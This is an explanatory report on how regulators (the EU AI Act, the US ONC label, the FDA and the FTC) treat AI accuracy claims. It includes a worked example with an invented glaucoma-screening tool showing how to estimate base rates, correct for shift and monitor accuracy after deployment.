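A published definition would clarify what the 100,000 refers to and which errors count as severe, but it would not show that the figure is right. The FTC's order against Workado addresses that problem by requiring evidence for every claim. Pieces may choose between a definition and an audit, so a hospital could get a clear explanation of a number that nobody outside the company has checked.

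## What laws and regulators require providers to state

Workado and Pieces had to support or explain their figures only after a regulator investigated them. Other rules set out what providers should state before anyone relies on a model. The European Union's rules are the broadest, but their accuracy duties don't apply until December 2027. The United States has a detailed rule for hospital software, but its duty to describe a tool's accuracy ends on 28 December 2026. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, mostly publishes recommendations.

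### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as scoring defendants' risk of reoffending, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Providers must supply instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, those instructions must include the system's "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics".

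Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy that deployers can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact on" it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used.

Neither article names a metric, so a provider could declare overall accuracy, an AUROC, or sensitivity and specificity. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think tank's paper on open questions about both articles, describes the Act's broad scope as a central difficulty, because the same words must cover many techniques and uses. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but providers don't have to use them.

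A provider that declares only a sensitivity and a specificity could argue that the base rate isn't a circumstance that affects these figures. The best argument that the Act requires more is Article 13(1), which requires that deployers be able "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A hospital can't interpret a flag without some idea of the PPV, which does depend on the base rate. No court has settled the question, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

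The Act's preamble supports the stricter reading. Recital 74 urges providers to give deployers accuracy information that is "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

### The new EU dates

High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses were due to come under these duties on 2 August 2026, and those in regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

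Systems already on the market before those dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except for public authorities' systems, which must comply by 2 August 2030. This rule suits accuracy poorly, because an accuracy figure can go out of date while the model stays the same. A private clinic could use an old model for years, on patients unlike those in its tests, without the provider having to declare its accuracy, while a competitor that redesigned its model to reduce errors would have to declare the new model's accuracy.

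The duties could also become narrower for some products, because the regulation allows the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where product safety law already gives equal protection. These products could include medical devices, so the Act's accuracy duty may not apply in full to a sepsis alarm sold as a medical device in Europe.

### The label for American hospital software

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for patient-records software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alarm, with certified software has had to describe the tool under 31 headings called source attributes. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from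 HIMSS, a health technology association, users must be able to see these attributes as a "plain language description" on the screen or through a link. The attributes include the tool's developer and funder, its intended use, unsuitable uses, and the data behind it.

Several headings concern accuracy. The developer has to state how valid and fair the tool is, both on test data from the same source as the training data and on data from elsewhere, and who did the external validation. Other headings cover how often the developer checks and updates the tool and how the tool performs on local data. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the aim was to let users decide for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid and effective.

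The label has two large gaps. Developers can mark some headings, including the external results, as unavailable. The rule also doesn't specify how to measure validity, so a developer could report only an AUROC, which was a poor guide to PPV in the tests of Epic's sepsis model.

At the end of 2025, ONC proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the label. The final rule of 26 October 2026 removes only 14 criteria, but it does remove the label. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the programme also no longer requires developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, or to regularly review and update the information about them.

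### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's 2007 guidance on reporting diagnostic test results is more exact about error rates than the EU's law, though it isn't binding and companies may meet the legal requirements in another way. It recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as both fractions, such as 490/500, and percentages, with 95% confidence intervals. It advises against leaving unclear results out of the calculation. If researchers compare a test with something less reliable than a reference standard, it recommends reporting how often the two agree and avoiding the words "sensitivity" and "specificity".

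In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. The guidance recommends that manufacturers report results for subgroups such as age, sex and ethnicity, describe the device's limitations, and explain how they will monitor it. It includes an example of a model card, which is a short summary of what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it performed.

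In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It acknowledged that changes in patients, clinical practice or input data can make a device less accurate. It asked which measures to use, what should trigger a new assessment, and how users' behaviour affects the results. The FDA said the request set out no proposed or final expectations, so it created no new duty to measure accuracy after release.

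Companies leave many figures out of their public summaries when no rule specifies which to include. Lin and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the summaries they read gave a sensitivity, and fewer than one in 20 gave the demographic make-up of the people tested.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

In July, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in which it says that companies could be committing illegal deception if they distort their models' answers for ideological purposes without telling users. The proposal does not address error rates. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and its co-signatories argue that the proposal would violate the right to free speech by making the government a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that it is vague enough to let officials put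 improper pressure on companies. The R Street Institute, in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), shares the agency's worry about conflicting state laws but also objects to federal policing of what AI systems say.

The FTC rule that applies to error rates is the general ban on deceptive conduct, which was the basis for the Workado order. The ban covers any accuracy figure a company publishes but doesn't require companies to publish one. A company that deletes "98% accurate" from its website without replacing it has complied, although its customers know no more about the product than before.

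### Four questions for each rule

| | Must it name the base rate? | Must it give results by group? | Must it be updated? | Is it for the person affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | No | "When appropriate" | Provider must monitor the system, with no express duty to revise the figure | No, for deployers |
| US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | No | Yes, but some results can be marked unavailable | Yes | No, for users of the software |
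| FDA guidance | No | Recommended for AI devices in the 2025 draft | Monitoring recommended in the 2025 draft | Only if patients or carers use the device |
| FTC ban on deceptive claims | No | No | A claim must not be misleading when the company makes it | Applies to claims made to consumers |

None of these rules requires a provider to state the base rate. The source attributes come closest, because a PPV measured on a hospital's own patients reflects how common the condition is there. But developers don't have to use PPV, and can leave out local results. The fractions the FDA recommends give the number of true cases and non-cases in the study, but not how common the condition is in a clinic.

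The rules on group results don't specify a measure either. The provider of a tool like COMPAS could give European deployers only the PPV for each group. COMPAS's PPV was similar for Black and white defendants, so this would report performance for specific groups but omit the gap in false positive rates that started the dispute. Requiring sensitivity, specificity and PPV for each group, with the number of people behind each figure, would prevent this.

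Providers also need to know which group each person belongs to, but European data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such information, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to deployers, so a hospital could check whether an alarm works equally well across groups of its own patients. Deployers have no equivalent duty to publish what they find.

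The EU requires providers to keep monitoring their high-risk systems after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, and must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The Act doesn't specify when a provider has to replace a declared figure. Article 13 requires the instructions to be "correct", which gives a regulator grounds to object to an old figure that monitoring has contradicted. The Commission could use the guidance to specify how large a change should lead to a new figure. Though incomplete, the EU duty goes further than STARD-AI, which doesn't require anyone to check accuracy again after a study.

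Most of the information is written for organisations or professionals. Under the AI Act, deployers that use listed high-risk systems to make decisions about people generally have to tell those people that they are doing so, and someone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Neither duty explicitly covers error rates. Providers also have to enter most listed systems in a public EU database, together with the instructions for use, so a job applicant could in principle look up the declared accuracy of the software that rejected them. Law enforcement systems go into a closed part of the database without their instructions, so a defendant scored by a tool like COMPAS, or a passer-by matched by a police camera, could not find the figure there.

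### The argument that labels are costly and nobody reads them

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists three reasons ONC gave for removing its label: clinicians rarely opened it while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that, when it proposed the removal, ONC cited a lack of evidence that the label was clinically useful.

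The cost argument is hard to assess because it is unclear how much of the expected savings comes from the label. The government expects the final rule to save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year forever, but that figure covers all 14 criteria the rule removes and the seven it revises. Developers could rightly argue that external validation costs much more than displaying the results, but the rule requiring the label let them mark external results as unavailable.

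The point about readers is stronger. A doctor with a flagged patient has no time to read 31 headings, and the mammography experiments suggest that few doctors would calculate the PPV from them. Critics reply that the label's main readers are the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. They could use it to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare the developer's claims with their own results. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label, and some made this point. It also notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, which weakens ONC's argument that another agency is responsible for their safety.

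The reply is right about who needs the information. If clinicians don't read a label at the bedside, ONC could have stopped requiring software to display it there and still required developers to give hospitals the information. One sentence giving the tool's local PPV would be more useful to clinicians than the full label. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the label to a nutrition label. Nutrition labels work partly because every manufacturer has to report the same quantities in the same units. Developers, however, could choose their own measures of validity, so even a careful buyer would have struggled to compare two tools.

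Hospitals can still demand the information when they buy a tool. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 headings into their contracts, ask for the information again with every update, and keep records of the alerts that staff override. A large hospital group may well get the information, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody able to judge the answers.

A Medicare pilot in six states shows what such records can reveal. AI tools from private companies help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinical staff reviewed them. If the reviewers did not overturn any of the AI's approvals, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that it had not, or 58%. This figure measures the tool in use, on the cases it received, though it isn't strictly an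 error rate, because the AI may have referred some requests to staff that needed human judgement. The public learned of the pilot's problems only because EFF sued for the records.

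## Writing and updating a statement: a worked example

The rules in the last section let a provider omit the base rate and keep publishing an old figure. This section uses an imaginary tool to show how a careful provider would do better. The tool reads photographs of the back of the eye and flags people who may have glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that can cause blindness. Like the example in the first section, it had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in a test where 10% of people had the condition. Its figures, dates and patients are invented, but the methods and the research on them are real.

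### The first statement

The provider tests the tool on 1,000 people and publishes this:

> This software flags people who may have glaucoma, so that a specialist can examine them. It does not diagnose glaucoma. It flags anyone who scores 60 or more out of 100. We tested version 1.0 on 1,000 adults whom opticians had referred to three hospital eye clinics between September and November 2025. Two specialists examined everyone without seeing the software's result. Of the 1,000 people, 100 had glaucoma, and the software flagged 90 of them. It also flagged 45 of the 900 people without glaucoma. So 90 of the 135 flags were right, or 67% (95% interval 58% to 74%). Sensitivity was 90% (83% to 94%) and specificity was 95% (93.4% to 96.2%). Where glaucoma is rarer, a smaller share of flags will be right, about 27% if 2% of people have it.

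The provider reports the specificity interval to one decimal place because a fraction of a percentage point can change the PPV a lot when a condition is rare, as it did for lateral flow tests. It also gives counts by age.

| Age | Had glaucoma | Rightly flagged | Did not have glaucoma | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 8 | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 to 64 | 42 | 39 | 470 | 17 |
| 65 and over | 50 | 43 | 370 | 28 |

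The tool made no mistakes on people under 40, but there were only 68 of them. If its actual false positive rate for this group were p, the chance of no false flags among 60 people would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms, 60 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/60, or 5%. The 3/n rule used earlier for facial recognition comes from this calculation.

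So the tool could be wrongly flagging young people almost as often as everyone else (5.4%). The limit for missed cases is much higher, because only eight young people had glaucoma. The rule gives 3/8, or 38%, but it is inaccurate for such small numbers, and the exact limit is 31%. If a provider printed "100% sensitivity for under-40s", it would be reporting a true result, but the tool could still be missing three in ten cases in that group.

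### Estimating the base rate in use

In January 2026, 40 general practices start using the tool. By the end of June it has checked 20,000 people and flagged 1,340 of them, or 6.7%, about half the share it flagged in the test. Nobody has examined these people yet, but the provider can estimate the base rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The flagged share is a mixture of right and wrong flags:

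share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For this tool, that is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. Bayes' rule then gives a PPV of 27%.

The estimate of the tool's base rate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.7%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty of this estimate, which depends on the number of people the tool has been used on and on the numbers of cases and non-cases in the original test. Over nine tenths of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from having tested specificity on only 900 people. The PPV would be about 2% if the true specificity were at the bottom of its interval and about 45%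 if it were at the top.

The estimate in Edwards and colleagues' own example is even less certain. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and the formula lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity was estimated from 32 people without HIV.

The formula doesn't work well for some inputs. If the tool had flagged only 4% of people, the base rate would come out below zero, which would mean that the error rates from the test did not fit the new patients. If sensitivity is barely higher than the false positive rate, the denominator is close to zero and the interval can widen sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The formula also cannot correct the results of a tool that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check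 on AI agents handling transactions that caught about a fifth of defect types. In one batch it reported no defects, so no correction was possible.

The same formula can correct chatbot scores that come from an AI grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A chatbot that is right half the time would score 60%, and the formula corrects this to (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 50%.

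### The assumption of label shift

The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in the practices as in the hospital clinics. Researchers call this assumption label shift, meaning only the base rate has changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. If an outbreak has made pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray, their method can estimate the new rate from the model's answers and its old table of errors. The method also handles models that choose between many conditions.

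Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that such changes are usually pure label shift. During an epidemic a disease becomes more common, but mutations and vaccines can also change its symptoms. Label shift is doubtful for the glaucoma tool too, because opticians sent people to the hospital clinics after noticing something wrong, so the cases there were probably more advanced than those in general practice.

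### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

A different assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of photographs has changed but a given photograph is as likely as before to come from someone with glaucoma. If the flagged and unflagged groups also each contain the same mix of photographs as before, a flag is still right 67% of the time, and the tool raises fewer flags.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
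|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Base rate | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| PPV | 27% | 67% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 81% |
| Specificity | 95% | 97.6% |

Both columns fit everything the provider has seen. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that, in general, even someone who knew the test data and the new inputs perfectly could not work out a model's accuracy without an assumption about how the link between inputs and answers had changed. A method that estimates accuracy correctly under label shift will be wrong under covariate shift.

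Some assumptions work well in practice. Garg and colleagues' own method finds the confidence level at which the share of test cases above it equals the model's accuracy, then uses the share of new cases above that level as its estimate of accuracy on them. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text data, but they say that it must also fail for some kinds of shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers a way to detect deterioration, but its guarantees also depend on assumptions. Label-free methods are useful as a prompt to investigate, though they can also raise alarms over harmless changes, as the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that methods for detecting shift can't measure how much worse a model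 has become without labels, and the provider needs that measurement for its statement.

### Checking 200 flagged people

The provider asks specialists to examine a random 200 of the 1,340 flagged people. They find glaucoma in 40, a PPV of 20% (15% to 26%). The covariate shift column is clearly wrong. The label shift figure of 27% is just outside the interval, so chance could explain part of the gap, but the best estimate is that the tool is raising more false flags than the new base rate alone would produce.

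A fall in sensitivity can't explain this. Out of every 10,000 people, the tool flags 670. If its specificity were 95%, it would wrongly flag at most 500, so at least 170 flags (25%) would be right. The exact minimum is 26.7%, for a tool that finds every case. If only 134 of the 670 flags are right, the tool wrongly flags 536 people, so its specificity is about 94.5%.

The tool may not have changed. The first test's interval for specificity was 93.4% to 96.2%, so the true figure could have been 94.5% all along. The patients' ages could also explain the drop. Among people without glaucoma in the test, the tool wrongly flagged 7.6% of those aged 65 and over but 3.6% of those aged 40 to 64. If 47% of the people without glaucoma in the practices are 65 or over, instead of 41% as in the test, and the rest are 40 to 64, those rates give a specificity of 94.5%. Whatever the cause, the provider should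 replace 27% with 20%.

### Checking people the tool did not flag

The 200 examinations provide almost no information about missed cases. In each row of the next table, the tool flags 670 of 10,000 people, and 134 of the flags are correct.

| Missed cases per 10,000 people | Sensitivity | Base rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 1.5% | 94.6% |
| 66 | 67% | 2.0% | 94.5% |
| 134 | 50% | 2.7% | 94.5% |

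To find out which row is closest, specialists have to examine people the tool did not flag. They examine a random 1,000 and find glaucoma in five. That implies about 47 missed cases among the 9,330 unflagged people in every 10,000, a base rate of 1.8% and a sensitivity of 74%. The interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 53% to 88%, because it depends mainly on those five cases. It overlaps the first test's interval of 83% to 94%, but sensitivity has probably fallen, as one would expect if people in general practice have earlier and subtler disease.

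Many organisations would skip this step, since examining 1,000 people to find five cases is expensive. If specialists saw only flagged people, every case in the records would be one the tool had caught, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Adding unflagged people whose doctors referred them for symptoms would not solve the problem, because they are more likely than other unflagged people to have glaucoma. The provider can reduce the cost by examining a larger share of people who scored just below 60 than of those who scored lower, since missed cases are more likely just below 60. It must then weight the results by the number of people in each score range.

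### Prediction-powered inference

A cheaper grader could do some of the specialists' work. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method, also called prediction-powered inference, that applies a cheap grader to many cases and uses a few true answers to correct its bias. Suppose a second AI program judges that 24% of the 200 audited people have glaucoma. The specialists found 20%, so the program's figure is 4 points too high. The program judges that 26% of the other 1,140 flagged people have glaucoma, so the corrected estimate is 26 − 4, or 22%. If the program and the specialists disagree about 12 of the 200 people, the interval is about 18% to 26%, narrower than the one from the specialists alone. With 24 disagreements, it would be hardly any narrower.

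The labelled cases must come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that the standard correction becomes biased when the base rate differs between the two, while the Rogan-Gladen formula does not. In the hospital test, the tool flagged 13.5% of people and 10% had glaucoma, so its flags overstated the base rate by 3.5 points. Subtracting those 3.5 points from the 6.7% flagged in the practices would give a base rate of 3.2%, instead of the formula's 2%. The original paper has a separate version of the correction for label shift.

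An AI grader doesn't always save money either. Lee and colleagues compared seven AI judges with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. For the same number of human labels, none would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, although one did on an easier set of questions.

### Checking again and again

The provider now wants to check the tool every month. Running an ordinary significance test each time would make the risk of a false alarm build up. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports that when clinical trials repeatedly test their accumulating data at the 5% level, the risk of at least one false positive is 14% after five tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100.

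Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that avoids this. It calculates an upper limit for the model's error rate in the original test and adds a tolerance, the largest increase the provider is willing to ignore. As labelled cases arrive, it calculates a lower limit for the average error rate in use, low enough to hold at every check. It raises an alarm when this lower limit passes the upper limit plus the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the provider chooses, however often the provider checks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a cheap grader to this test so that it can detect problems sooner with the same number of true labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that does this for weekly batches, though its guarantee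 is approximate and each batch needs enough labels.

These tests are slow to detect changes in long-running tools because they track the average error rate since monitoring began. If a model's error rate were 5% for a year and then doubled, the average would be only 6% three months later. The provider can limit the delay by starting a new average with each new statement.

Monitoring also has to track the right figure. The glaucoma tool was wrong about 5.5% of people in the hospital test and about 5.8% in the practices, so monitoring overall errors would have shown almost no change while the PPV fell from 67% to 20%.

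### Alerts that change the outcome

Specialists can check for glaucoma within weeks of a flag, before treatment has much effect. A tool that predicted who would go blind within five years would be harder to monitor. Suppose it flags 100 people, 40 of whom would go blind without treatment, and treatment saves the sight of 20. The records will show 20 people going blind, so the PPV will seem to be 20% instead of 40%. Retraining the model on these records would make it underestimate the risk for such people. A sepsis alarm has the same problem if early antibiotics stop a flagged patient from meeting the criteria for sepsis.

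Withholding treatment from some flagged people to measure accuracy would usually be unethical. The provider can instead report that the figure includes the effect of treatment, and compare it with results from before the alerts began or from sites that run the model without issuing alerts. A participant in workshops held by the US standards agency NIST raised this issue by asking how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the question among the difficulties of detecting when a model gets worse.

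### Two finished texts

A notice for patients can be short:

> This software checks eye photographs for signs of glaucoma. Of every 1,000 people it checks at our practices, it flags about 67, and about 13 of the 67 have glaucoma. If it flags you, you need an eye examination, but you probably don't have the disease. Of the 933 people it does not flag, about 5 have glaucoma, so see an optician if your sight changes. We measured these figures between January and September 2026. Don't rely on them after 30 June 2027.

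The statement uses natural frequencies, which have strong evidence behind them, but the provider should still test the wording on patients. The practices need more detail.

| | First test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing whom a specialist should examine | Same |
| Place and date | Three hospital eye clinics, September to November 2025 | 40 general practices, January to June 2026 |
| Version and threshold | 1.0, score of 60 | 1.0, score of 60 |
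| People checked | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Reference standard | Two specialists examined everyone | Two specialists examined a random 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged people by September 2026 |
| Base rate | 10% | 1.8% |
| Share flagged | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| PPV | 67% (58% to 74%) | 20% (15% to 26%) |
| NPV | 98.8% (97.9% to 99.4%) | 99.5% (98.8% to 99.8%) |
| Sensitivity | 90% (83% to 94%) | 74% (53% to 88%) |
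| Specificity | 95.0% (93.4% to 96.2%) | 94.5% (94.1% to 95.0%) |
| Right flags, under 65 | 47 of 64 | 18 of 80 |
| Right flags, 65 and over | 43 of 71 | 22 of 120 |
| Not known | Accuracy in general practice | Sensitivity by age; accuracy with other cameras |
| Expiry date | Replaced on 1 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 |
| Provider will correct it within 30 days if | | The share flagged in any month is below 5.4% or above 8.0%; monthly audits show that the PPV is below 15%; or the model, threshold or cameras change |

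This is close to a model card, like the example in the FDA's draft guidance. A card that describes only the model would include only the first column. The second column depends on the practices, so another customer would need its own version of it.

### When to replace the statement

With about 3,300 people a month and no real change, the share flagged would fall outside the monthly limits of 5.4% and 8.0% by chance about once in 370 months. But this check would miss some serious problems. If sensitivity fell from 74% to 50%, the share flagged would drop only from 6.7% to 6.3%, because so few people have glaucoma. So the provider has to keep examining random samples of flagged and unflagged people, and it must publish new results by the expiry date even if no alarm goes off.

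The 15% limit for PPV is a judgement about workload. Specialists examine five people for each case they find when PPV is 20%, and nearly seven when it is 15%. Published guidance offers little help with such choices. Rao and colleagues' report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" to trigger a review, but the report leaves open how often to monitor and what should prompt a new evaluation. It also lists the lack of reliable answers to check against as a barrier. Here, the specialists' examinations provide those answers, at some expense.

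A new version of the model needs a notice even if its accuracy improves. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases where a model starts giving a different answer for the same input and its users can't tell why. In its example, an updated tool for stroke patients improves slightly overall but recommends transferring some older patients more often. Doctors who had learned when to trust the old version don't know that the tool's behaviour has changed. Announcing every small change would overwhelm them, so the paper proposes a notice whenever the measured change since the tool was first deployed passes a threshold. Measuring from first deployment also catches small updates that add up to a large change.

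They suggest a one-line banner on the doctor's screen, with a link to a summary of what changed and for whom, and a full record for managers and auditors. For the glaucoma tool, the banner could read, "Updated 1 March 2027: flags more people over 65 than before." They have not tested whether such banners help. They leave each provider to decide which updates are too small to announce, but want it to record those decisions so that others can review them.
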